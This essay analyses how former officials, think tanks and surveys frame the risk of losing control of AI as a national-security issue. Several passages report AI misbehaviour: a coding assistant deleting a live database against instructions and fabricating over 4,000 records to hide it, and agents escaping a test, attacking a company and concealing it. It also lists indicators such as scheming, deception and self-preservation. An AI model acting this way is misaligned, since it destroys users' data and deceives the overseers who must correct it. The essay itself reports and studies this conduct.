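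The paper puts AI systems in the role of the enemy. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift away from safe behavior. One of its real examples is from 2025, when an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the damage.

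This wording changes the subject less than the others. The danger is still an AI system that people cannot control, and it can come from an American company as easily as a Chinese one. The method also suits skeptical officials, who only have to agree that certain behavior would be worrying and that someone should look for it. Gladstone had asked the government for such a framework in 2024, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues worked out what it might contain.

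Their warning scale runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental failure of control that causes large-scale harm). They decline to say where the world stood on it in early 2026. The OpenAI agents that escaped a few months later show how hard the scale would be to use. Level 1 covers behavior seen only in research or controlled tests, and the agents escaped from a test. But they also attacked a real company and tried to hide it, which fits Level 4, where the signs include concealment, measurable harm, and three or more indicators in one case. An official would need to know whether the setting or the behavior counts for more.

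All seven indicators describe misbehavior by AI systems, so they also miss part of what the paper defines as loss of control. The paper distinguishes losing control *of* AI, when a system gets around its limits, from losing control *to* AI, when people gradually surrender their decisions. It compares the second to Soviet citizens who ceded their property and freedom to a party that came to exist mainly for its own survival. A ministry could hand every important decision to an honest, obedient AI without triggering any of the indicators. To catch that, analysts would have to watch the ministry, for example by checking whether its staff could still do the work without the AI.

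### What securitization theory explains

International relations scholars use the term "securitization" for turning a problem into a security matter. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. A speaker makes a "securitizing move" by presenting something as a threat to the survival of a thing people value, such as a state, and claiming that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics. The move succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it.

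Securitization theory does not cover whether a threat is real. An invasion and an imaginary plot can go through the same process, so describing a warning about AI as securitization does not refute it.

Buzan and his co-authors list three conditions that help a move succeed. The first is a story with a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. Loss of control fits this well, since its worst forms are irreversible. The second is a speaker with authority, such as a former official. The third is a threat with features that people already associate with danger, such as tanks or a history of hostility. A security official would see many more of these features in the Chinese Communist Party than in American AI companies, which may help explain why writers who wanted to be heard in Washington gave China a larger part in the story.

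Thierry Balzacq put more weight on the audience in his 2005 article "The Three Faces of Securitization." He argued that speakers have to adjust their language to the audience's experience and to the circumstances of the time. Those circumstances changed a great deal between the two Gladstone documents. President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so a plan for licensing American companies had little chance with the administration, while a plan for beating China had a better one. The brothers may also have become more worried about China during their interviews, and there is no way to tell the two explanations apart from the documents alone.

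Security language makes the warning more urgent, because governments act faster when they believe national survival is at risk. It also identifies who is responsible for the problem. Officials had once told the Harris brothers that AI risk was some other team's job, but espionage clearly belongs to counterintelligence agencies and smuggled chips to export control officers. Security language also lets officials use existing tools, including security clearances, intelligence collection and nonproliferation rules. But most of these tools were designed for human enemies, so they are more useful against a thief than against a model that its own developer has trained badly.

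Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to deal with problems through normal politics, partly because security claims can justify secrecy. Harris and Harris redact whole paragraphs and randomize the length of the gaps. That is reasonable for a method of destroying a data center, but they also redact parts of their strategy toward China, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would be wise. Secrecy could be especially harmful to work on loss of control, because independent researchers find many of the flaws in AI systems. The brothers see some of this danger and want technical staff to be able to speak to the government without going through company executives.

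Rewording the risk for a security audience may also encourage distrust of agreements with China. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. Yet two months later, Beall asked Congress to prepare for a narrow dialogue with Beijing. The two positions partly overlap, since Beall wanted any agreement to be verifiable and the brothers want the project to develop chips that could make verification possible. They think those chips are years away, though, and the case for talking is strongest before either country gets close to superintelligence.

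### Honest translation or fuel for a race?

The best argument for the new wording is that theft and sabotage make loss of control more likely. A thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards and run it with less care than its developer would. An enemy who tampers with a model during training might disable the methods meant to control it. Theft can also erase a country's lead, leaving its developers less time to spend on safety. Harris and Harris conclude that security and control "aren't separable."

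MIRI, which has no particular interest in competition with China, supports part of this. It told Romney's office that measures against theft would probably also help, at least at first, to stop a model from copying itself to a less secure computer, but it wanted additional measures designed for that purpose. Protecting an AI from theft also does not make it obedient.

The new wording also drew on existing concerns. Gladstone had warned about stolen models in 2024, and some of its sources inside AI companies shared that worry. The brothers changed how much space they gave to each danger and how they proposed to deal with it. They kept the finding that researchers might be unable to control superintelligence and stated it more plainly than many advocates of a national project would.

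But a reader who believes that China is about to win will want to hurry, which is one of the main ways to lose control. Harris and Harris reply, as Beall did, that a lead gives developers time for safety work, but this again depends on developers using it that way. The brothers also warn that close to superintelligence, "pushing forward could create more problems than it solves." Yet in the same report they say that security measures must not slow researchers down too much. Their main message, and the one an official is most likely to remember, is that the country should start building within months.

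The race could also become real because people say it is. The brothers say it is already under way and point to a trillion-yuan Chinese investment in AI infrastructure. That money could pay for either ordinary commercial AI or superintelligence. If American officials take the investment as proof of a Chinese superintelligence program and start their own, Chinese officials will have much better evidence of an American one.

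One way to judge each document is to ask how much of it would still be useful if China stopped developing advanced AI. Nearly all of the 2024 plan would still be useful, and so would the 2026 warning system. The deterrence strategy would lose most of its purpose, apart from its measures against terrorists and its advice on controlling AI. Much of *America's Superintelligence Project* would lose its urgency, but its proposals for control research, independent approval and whistleblower protection would be easier to carry out, because nobody could say there was no time for them.

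The brothers' most useful idea for preventing loss of control may be to use ordinary spying to learn much more about Chinese AI. They suggest the United States might then be able to decide not to build superintelligence at all if it seemed uncontrollable, an option it lacks today. A president who knew that China was far behind would have time to wait. Harris and Harris give this idea a few lines and redact the rest of the paragraph.

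## Do national security professionals share the fear?

Beall, Carson and the Harris brothers speak for themselves or their organizations, and plenty of former officials testify about AI without mentioning loss of control. The best evidence of what a larger group thinks is the Institute for Security and Technology's September 2026 survey of 111 national security practitioners. Most respondents saw a real chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But they worried more about people misusing AI, and most thought human extinction very unlikely. Nearly all of them had already worked on AI, so the survey is weak evidence of what the rest of the national security establishment thinks.

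### Who answered

The institute collected the answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026, with funding from the Future of Life Institute and help from the Forecasting Research Institute. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. The institute offered $150 for completing the questionnaire, which had more than 70 questions and took up to 50 minutes. Sixteen of the 111 participants answered in an interview.

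Eighty-seven percent of the group had served in the U.S. government or still did, for a median of ten years. Of these, 47 percent had worked at the Pentagon, 36 percent at the State Department and a third in the Executive Office of the President. The group included former under secretaries and retired lieutenant generals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the report, said at the launch event that her organization had found such people very difficult to reach (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

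More than 93 percent of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. Over half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, while 16 percent named intelligence. The institute had little reason to invite a submarine captain or a Middle East analyst who never thinks about AI, and such people had little reason to spend 50 minutes on the questions. The sample therefore represents, at most, Americans who work on AI in or near the security agencies and belong to the institute's extended network. Cybersecurity Dive fairly called the report a "high-quality snapshot" of the fears and expectations behind AI policy conversations, since the respondents are the people having those conversations.

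In the report's foreword, Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that they chose the sample size to keep the group from being "overly biased in either direction." A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if worried people are more likely to receive and accept an invitation. In their discussion of limitations, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue.

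The survey is also not fully independent of the wider debate about AI risk. Respondents' median guess for the arrival of AGI, which the survey defined as human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032. The report notes that this is close to professional forecasters' predictions and treats the agreement as a sign that different groups have noticed the same leap in capability. But people who work on AI policy read those forecasts, and some of them may also have read the Gladstone report or attended a briefing by its authors. Because the answers are confidential, nobody outside the project can check whether any of the public messengers took part.

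### The main results

| Question | Answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33 percent; middle half from 15 to 75 percent; 87 percent of respondents said 10 percent or more | Main survey |
| What are the top three AI threats to U.S. national security? | Adversarial misuse 72 percent, automated disinformation 51 percent, security flaws in AI systems 39 percent, humans gradually ceding agency 39 percent | Main survey |
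| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 40 percent said at least 5 percent; 26 percent said at least 10 percent | Main survey |
| How likely is AI-driven human extinction within 50 years? | A majority said less than 1 percent | Main survey |
| Is the risk of catastrophe above the level society should accept? | 45 percent above, 16 percent in the same range, 39 percent below | 56 people who gave a figure for both |
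| Could operators regain control of an AI that exceeded its scope in cyberspace? | 48 percent said it depends on implementation; none were highly confident | 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts |

The first result has attracted the most attention, but its meaning depends on what respondents understood by "outside human control." Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not print the questionnaire, and the institute has described the question in two ways. The report mentions only AI operating outside human control, which could cover something as limited as the escape of OpenAI's agents. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds "with no way to regain it," which would bring the scenario much closer to the one Gladstone described.

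The other answers fit the milder meaning better. Only 40 percent of respondents saw even a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 2050. A typical respondent who really gave permanent loss of control a one-in-three chance within a decade must also have expected it to do fairly little harm in most cases. Some people may believe this, especially if they were thinking of a gradual handover of decisions. Others may have been inconsistent. Seventeen of the 111 gave AI timelines that contradicted themselves, as when someone names a later year for a 10 percent chance of an event than for a 50 percent chance.

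### What a median of 33 percent means

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the respondents' median estimate of the probability that people will lose control of AI within 10 years was 33 percent. About half gave a figure of 33 percent or lower, and about half gave 33 percent or higher. The institute's press release and the report's web page both state that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years," which most readers would take to mean that a third of the respondents expect people to lose control of AI.

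Suppose five people put the chance of loss of control at 5, 15, 33, 75 and 90 percent. The median is 33 percent, and two of the five think loss of control is more likely than not. If those two had said 40 and 45 percent, the median would still be 33 percent, but nobody would think it more likely than not.

Roughly a quarter to a half of the respondents thought it more likely than not that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. This range is estimated from the published figures, because the report does not give the exact share. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, so about a quarter of the respondents said 75 percent or more. About half said 33 percent or less.

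Mauro records Mariami Tkeshelashvili saying at the launch event that respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years." This is wrong, because the median respondent gave odds of two to one against it. DiMolfetta's (2026) headline on the news site Nextgov, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, was much closer to the data and is alarming enough without exaggeration. When nearly nine in ten people in an experienced group see at least a 10 percent chance of something they think could happen within a decade, officials should at least find out what they have in mind.

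### Misuse comes first

Nearly three-quarters of respondents included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among their top three threats. Similarly, after Gladstone's report, the State Department's nonproliferation bureau kept funding work on misuse but dropped misalignment from its stated objectives. People who have spent their careers on foreign enemies may naturally give priority to the AI danger that involves one, though they may also be right that misuse is more urgent.

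Among the leading answers, the closest to loss of control was "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems," at 39 percent. Several written comments describe this slower form of the danger in practical terms. One respondent worried about "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied."

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a British survey in which AI researchers answered an open question about what worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, although a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future systems. Loss of control can look like a mainstream concern when respondents estimate its probability instead, so advocates and skeptics can each find a survey result that suits them.

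Respondents were also evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent skeptical. This is awkward for the institute's proposal to watch AI the way intelligence analysts watch an enemy, since many security professionals doubt that the signs would appear in time. Even those who expected signs worried that the government had no procedure for acting on them.

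Some respondents rejected the whole discussion. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI [artificial superintelligence] are useful constructs to inform policy." Others thought companies defined the terms to attract investment. Twenty of them said the transition from AGI to superintelligence would never happen.

### How much risk is acceptable?

The institute's press release opens with the claim that a majority of national security experts think the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe is at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing AI leadership. That majority, 61 percent, is 34 of the only 56 people who gave concrete answers about both the risk and their limit. Those 56 were about half the sample, so the 34 make up about 31 percent of everyone who took the survey.

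Of the 34 respondents who put the risk "at or above" their limit, nine chose the same range for both, such as "1 percent to under 5 percent." Someone who chose that range twice could have thought that the risk was 2 percent and that society should accept up to 4 percent. Only 25 people, or 45 percent of the 56, clearly put the risk above their limit, yet a heading in the report's appendix states that "most experts" did so.

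Even if the 56 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could be slightly below half. The institute did not select them at random, which adds an error that nobody can calculate.

The question also covered any catastrophe AI might cause, including a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus. Respondents ranked misuse highly, so many probably had something like that in mind. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili nevertheless described the result as a judgment about "the risk of humans losing control over AI."

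Thirty-five percent of respondents set the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe below 1 percent, 12 percent set it at 20 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit. Shanahan and Reiner compare the exercise to Arthur Compton's calculation before the first atomic test. Compton's colleagues could at least agree that igniting the atmosphere was unacceptable at almost any probability, while these respondents did not agree on what risks were worth taking to lead in AI.

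Respondents also did not agree on slowing down. In the foreword, Shanahan and Reiner write that respondents' preferred balance between speed and safety is "already tilted toward caution." Thirty-two percent leaned toward safety, 29 percent toward speed, and 38 percent chose a balance, so the tilt is tiny, amounting to about three people. Respondents agreed much more about testing AI models, which 74 percent rated as effective or highly effective against catastrophic risks.

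The survey closed on July 15, before most of the summer's AI security incidents became public. Respondents knew about Anthropic's Mythos model, and several wrote that their timelines had shortened in recent months, but they did not yet know that OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked another company. Tkeshelashvili thought the incidents would have influenced the results, which seems likely, but only a repeat of the survey could show how much. The existing answers are most useful as a baseline for that comparison.

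### What former officials have signed

Several better-known former officials have given their opinions under their own names. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama, signed the Statement on Superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it.

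The ban is far more drastic than anything Beall asked of Congress. But signing a two-condition statement does not show how likely the signer thinks a disaster is. Someone could support the ban because they see a 50 percent chance of extinction, or a 1 percent chance, or because they fear superintelligence would put everyone out of work. The statement's introduction mentions unemployment and lost freedoms as well as loss of control and extinction. Mullen and Rice endorsed the ban, but neither gave a security analysis with their endorsement.

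The endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are more revealing, because the endorsers chose their own words. Jon Wolfsthal, the former arms control director, accepted the book's central argument. Fiona Hill, a former senior director at the National Security Council, called it a serious book and an urgent plea to step back from self-destruction. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary of homeland security, said the issue demanded attention but readers did not have to agree with the book's predictions or solutions. Shanahan doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction. All four endorsements help sell the book, but only Wolfsthal and Hill clearly support its warning. An official who sees the names without the quotations could easily assume that all four do.

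Shanahan's foreword to the survey is consistent with his endorsement. He and Reiner argue that the people closest to the technology cannot agree on whether a loss of control would be visible in time, and they call for building the capacity, inside and outside government, to run tests that could settle the question. They do not predict a loss of control. Shanahan, a retired general who spent his last years in uniform buying AI for the Pentagon, is well placed to make their argument because he can point to the military's experience that algorithms fail where the data are worst and the stakes are highest.

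The survey's anonymity lets respondents admit to doubts or fears that might embarrass them at work, but it also prevents readers from judging what any individual knows. The statement's signers are accountable for their views, but nobody publishes a list of the former officials who read it and declined to sign. MIRI says officials praised its book privately but would not do so publicly, which suggests that the signatures understate the concern in Washington. However, those officials may have praised the book out of politeness because MIRI had sent them free copies.

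The Institute for Security and Technology says in its press release that a "strong consensus" for mandatory regulation in the anonymous answers has not led to broad public calls for it. The evidence for this consensus is thin. It comes from the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section, and it concerns AI cyber risks. Ninety-three percent of them favored some kind of standard, but only 26 percent preferred mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. In the main survey, the question closest to the ban that Mullen and Rice want was about what kind of system AI developers should prioritize. Only 10 percent chose systems that are both highly autonomous and general-purpose, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build. Respondents who did not choose such systems may still oppose banning them.

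### The Pentagon's answer

Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the public alarm about AI at a defense industry conference on September 10, 2026. Two days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had announced his resignation from Anthropic and written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Michael said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about AI destroying jobs and humanity, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). He attributed the alarm to fear of data centers and of change, and said the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the harms.

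His reported remarks contain no argument that AI systems will stay under control. He treated worries about unemployment, data centers and extinction as a single mood, although these are separate problems, each with its own evidence. The free market is also a strange remedy for loss of control, because Gladstone and many others think competition makes companies careless.

Michael has a stake in the debate. He leads the Pentagon's effort to speed up AI adoption, and he helped run negotiations with Anthropic that broke down after the company asked for extra safeguards on military use. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. But unlike the former officials who warn about AI, Michael holds office, and his view is close to official policy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the department's January 2026 AI strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh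 the risks of imperfect alignment."

That sentence at least allows for imperfect alignment. Whether the trade is sensible depends on how imperfect the alignment is and what the AI controls. A faulty program that orders spare parts might well be worth the risk, but the strategy's reasoning is much weaker for a system that can act by itself on military networks.

Some survey respondents were serving officials, many of whom presumably disagreed with Michael. The published results do not separate them from former officials, so they cannot show whether people become more worried after leaving government or just feel freer to say so.

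### RAND's test of the extinction claim

A more careful challenge came from RAND, a research organization that has long worked for the Pentagon. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines whether AI could plausibly kill every human being through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. It does not estimate the probability.

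The researchers found that extinction would be very hard to achieve because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 survivors, and an AI would have to hunt them down or attack them in some other way. The researchers thought nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone, even if an AI could set off the world's arsenals. They found the biological route more plausible, though very difficult. The climate route would require making gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, on an industrial scale that people would have time to notice.

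Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as a goal, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it, and be able to survive without human maintenance. These requirements give a security agency specific things to watch for. For example, officials can find out whether an AI could run a power plant without human workers, even if they cannot judge whether it is misaligned.

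The researchers could not rule out extinction, and they thought governments should take the possibility seriously. They also asked a narrower question than Gladstone did. An AI that killed a tenth of humanity, or permanently took over the government without killing anyone, would count as a terrible loss of control but not as extinction.

Their conclusions fit well with the survey. Most respondents put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent, and many of them put the chance of loss of control much higher. Advocates who equate the two, as the title of MIRI's book does, ask security officials to accept the less certain claim. A former official would probably find it easier to persuade colleagues that people might lose control of an AI than that everyone would then die.

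### Is military AI the nearer danger?

Other critics accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but think the armed forces are a more likely source than an escaped superintelligence. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September 2026, revealed that a false intelligence report had circulated in the U.S. military that spring, during the war with Iran. An analyst at Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report, which said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning to act on it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* repeated officials' warnings that such mistakes could lead to "catastrophic miscalculations."

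*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes an incident in which a person asked an AI model for help, the model produced something false, and other people prepared to intercept a ship belonging to a nuclear power. The model had no bad intentions and had not escaped anyone's control. Biddle contrasts the muted reaction to this incident with the panic over rogue AI, and complains that predictions of extinction by rogue AI are vague about how it would happen, whereas this incident had a clear path to war.

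He is right that the ship incident deserved more attention. But his claim that it could have led to human extinction is as speculative as the claims he criticizes. The interception would have had to start a war with China that became nuclear and then killed everyone, and the RAND study gives reasons to doubt the last step. RAND's list of requirements also addresses part of his complaint about vagueness, though it does little to reassure people who think extinction is likely.

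Peter Singer, whose books are widely read in the U.S. military, makes a related argument in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. He does not expect AI to start a nuclear war soon and thinks the fear of machines launching weapons has distracted people from more realistic threats. AI Frontiers' *Peter W Singer* summarizes this view alongside his credentials. Slovic and Lin (2026) raise a similar concern in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, although their title seems to contradict his. They argue that existing AI could worsen leaders' mental blind spots, speed up a crisis and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

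The usual safeguard is to require that a human make the final decision to launch. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed this principle in November 2024, which Shanahan takes as a sign of growing international agreement. In the survey, 96 percent of respondents supported it. But a president who makes the final decision can still start a war by mistake if an AI system gives a false warning. The New Republic raises a similar problem with "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable an enemy's missiles before they leave the ground. If AI helps one country find and destroy another's weapons very quickly, the second country may decide to fire early, even with humans in charge on both sides.

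The survey offers considerable support for this argument. When respondents ranked the risks of military AI, 62 percent put in their top three the risk that AI would make operations too fast for humans to command. No other military risk ranked higher. Among the 42 people who answered the nuclear section, 62 percent chose faulty AI recommendations as a top-three risk, and the same share chose excessive trust in machines under time pressure. In their written answers, they feared an accidental nuclear war more than a deliberate attack.

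Many security professionals do fear losing control, but often in the sense Danzig described in 2018, where people build a complicated system, rely on it too much and fail to notice when it goes wrong. Both dangers can be real, and independent testing would help with both, but the other remedies differ. Gladstone's proposed license for training powerful models would have done nothing about the false report on the Chinese ship. A second analyst with access to the original intelligence might have caught the mistake before anyone started planning to board the ship.

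## How independent are these messengers of the AI safety movement?

A former Pentagon official's warning about AI is most useful to a skeptical senator if the official reached it independently. If the official learned the argument from researchers the senator already distrusts, and the foundations that fund those researchers also fund the official's work, the senator is hearing the same opinion from someone with stronger credentials. In 2024, Mark Beall contrasted national security professionals with "self-promoted" effective altruists, which invites the question of how independent the two groups are.

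Four kinds of ties to the movement could make these messengers less independent: money, personal history in the movement, shared staff and networks, and borrowed arguments. Money raises the suspicion that a group says what its funders want to hear. Personal history and shared networks suggest that messengers may have got their views from the movement rather than from their time in government. If a borrowed argument is wrong, everyone who borrowed it repeats the mistake, though borrowing it casts no doubt on their honesty.

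The AI safety movement is also wider than effective altruism. The Future of Life Institute, for example, received a very large gift from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a guide on the movement's online forum. A group can truthfully say it takes no effective altruist money and still depend on people who have campaigned about AI catastrophe for years.

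### Gladstone's money and its ideas

Gladstone has the best claim to financial independence. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the firm had taken no outside funding and had no affiliation with organizations that had "a vested interest in the outcome of our assessment." The State Department's $250,000 and the later federal awards are consistent with his statement. But as a private company, Gladstone does not have to publish its accounts or name its customers, so outsiders cannot check the rest of its income.

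Gladstone's ideas are much less independent of the AI safety movement. Penguin Random House calls the firm "an AI safety company" in its biography of Jeremie. Gladstone took most of its argument about loss of control from alignment research, including the power-seeking theorem and the examples of misaligned programs.

Edouard Harris had also contributed to that research. He made his LessWrong remark about the paperclip maximizer while answering a reader's question about his work, which extended the theorem's definition of power to a world containing both a human and an AI. He went on to suggest a small experiment. Critics who quoted the remark as a sign of doomsday thinking were unfair to him, but they had found a real connection between him and the AI safety movement.

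Gladstone's own contributions were its interviews with AI company staff and its policy proposals. An official who had already read MIRI's arguments would have learned more from Gladstone about conditions inside the companies, but would have found mostly the same argument about whether a misaligned system would seek power.

### Two advocacy groups and their donors

Beall grew closer to the AI safety movement after he left Gladstone. When VentureBeat asked him in March 2024 whether his new super PAC would seek money from EA organizations, he did not rule it out and said he wanted "as big of a coalition as we possibly can."

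His next organization, the AI Policy Network, was funded by people whose names are not public. In *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, its chief operating officer, Jeffrey Starr, told prospective donors in 2025 that it had received $629,000 in the previous twelve months and had pledges of another $125,000, all from individuals. One donor who gave a name, Jesse Richardson, contributed $100,000 in response to the appeal and wrote that the political side of AI safety was underfunded.

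The staff have clearer ties to the movement. According to Starr, the person who guides the network's legislative strategy did safety research at MIRI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence. Another had researched AI governance at Oxford.

The network also has a sister organization, the AI Policy Institute, which runs opinion polls and supports the network's work. Daniel Colson directs both, and Beall is the institute's president. Manifund's *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education* puts the institute's charitable income at about $2.3 million over twelve months. The two grants it itemizes, totaling $1.635 million, came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped found the Future of Life Institute.

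Even commentary on the messengers can come from people who later become their colleagues. For example, Peter Wildeford, the forecaster who wrote about Beall's 2025 House hearing, is now the institute's head of policy.

None of this is improper, and both organizations openly say that much of their work is about humanity losing control of AI. Beall does have Pentagon experience. But since joining these organizations, he has been part of the AI safety movement by any ordinary definition, regardless of his opinion of effective altruists.

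Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, has a more direct link to Coefficient Giving, the largest funder associated with effective altruism. The group, which Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded in late 2023, lists Coefficient Giving among its supporters, along with the Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action. Readers who remember the controversy over Coefficient Giving under its old name, Open Philanthropy, could easily miss the connection.

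Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation — General Support* announces a grant of $3 million over two years to Carson's group, under the funder's program on risks from advanced AI. Impala, a database of nonprofit finances, lists one grant to the group, for $2.9 million from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund in 2024, which probably accounts for most of the $3 million. The group does not say on its website how much each donor gave, so Open Philanthropy's share of its budget is unclear.

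The group says it runs independently of its donors and refuses money from for-profit corporations. Carson and his wife are donors too, which at least suggests he believes in the work. His interest in chatbots and children also goes well beyond the risks the grant program addresses.

### The survey's partner

The Future of Life Institute funded the survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and was a partner in it. In IST's announcement, *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's national security lead, Hamza Chaudhry, said that consulting security professionals was essential for matching policy to "the scale of the risks ahead." He was assuming the risks were large before anyone had answered the survey. The same month, the Future of Life Institute published its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

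Under its *Intellectual Independence Policy*, the Institute for Security and Technology keeps control of its work and accepts money only from donors who do not try to influence its research. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say they alone are responsible for their analysis, though they thank Chaudhry in their list of contributors. The policy can protect a study's conclusions, but funders still influence which studies are done. For example, the Future of Life Institute paid for a survey about losing control of AI but could have funded one on another subject, such as slow procurement.

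The published data suggest that the policy mostly worked. Most respondents thought extinction very unlikely, and they were almost evenly divided between speed and safety, which does not help an organization that wants a ban. Two of the four authors also came from another organization, the Forecasting Research Institute. The publicity is less reassuring, because the errors in the press release and at the launch event made respondents sound more worried than they were. Those errors help the funder's campaign, but think tanks exaggerate their findings to get attention even when no funder benefits.

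On August 11, 2026, after the survey closed and shortly before the report came out, Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announced an $875,000 grant for a second joint project, on AI that improves itself. Impala's *Institute for Security and Technology* lists the think tank's total revenue in 2024 as $3.6 million. The grant equals about a quarter of that, though the think tank may spend it over several years. The survey announcement doesn't give the size of the first grant. A research group that hopes for more money has a reason to please its funder, even if the funder never asks for anything.

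Still, the institute did not begin as a project of the AI safety movement. Grantable's *Institute for Security and Technology*, which draws on tax filings, finds $8.9 million in grants to the institute from 2020 to 2024. About $8 million came from the Craig Newmark, Hewlett and McGovern foundations, which are not primarily AI safety funders.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge as donors, along with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon's cloud business and the German foreign ministry. It gives no amounts, and some donors are anonymous. Coefficient Giving also supported a task force on protecting AI companies from the most capable foreign spies. The institute's work on military AI began well before most of this money arrived, but its most prominent work on loss of control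 appeared at about the same time as the new funders.

### Jason Matheny and RAND

Jason Matheny has stronger security credentials and an older connection to the movement than most of the messengers. Before he took over RAND, he led technology and national security policy at the White House, served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and directed IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Synthetic biotech, DARPA for intelligence and AI regulation*.

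Before he directed IARPA, Matheny worked on existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the places where the modern argument about AI catastrophe developed. In 2016, while running the agency, he gave a talk, *Government-driven science and technology*, at an effective altruism conference. His interest in human extinction therefore did not come from leading an intelligence agency.

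Open Philanthropy has given RAND at least $27 million since 2023, all for Matheny to spend at his discretion. When it announced the first gift, $5.5 million for policy training and research, Open Philanthropy praised his earlier work at IARPA and in the White House. It also lists $10.5 million in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), $2.5 million in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* (2024), and $6 million for a single research center in *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. The remaining $2.5 million is listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). RAND's annual revenue is hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly from government, so the gifts matter much more to its AI work than to RAND as a whole.

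In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND researchers had played a key part in President Biden's executive order on AI, in a year when RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* recounts that Politico described Matheny and his colleague Jeff Alstott as well-known effective altruists who had worked together in the Biden White House. RAND had reportedly supplied "substantial" drafts for the order, especially for the part requiring developers to report on their most powerful models.

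RAND's spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. Matheny had already publicly acknowledged that RAND helped, so the dispute was mainly over how much. Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND center that Open Philanthropy had helped fund, told VentureBeat that the article had a "conspiratorial tone," since advising policymakers "is literally what we do." He said the provisions on securing model weights, which his center had studied, were part of voluntary commitments the White House had obtained months earlier.

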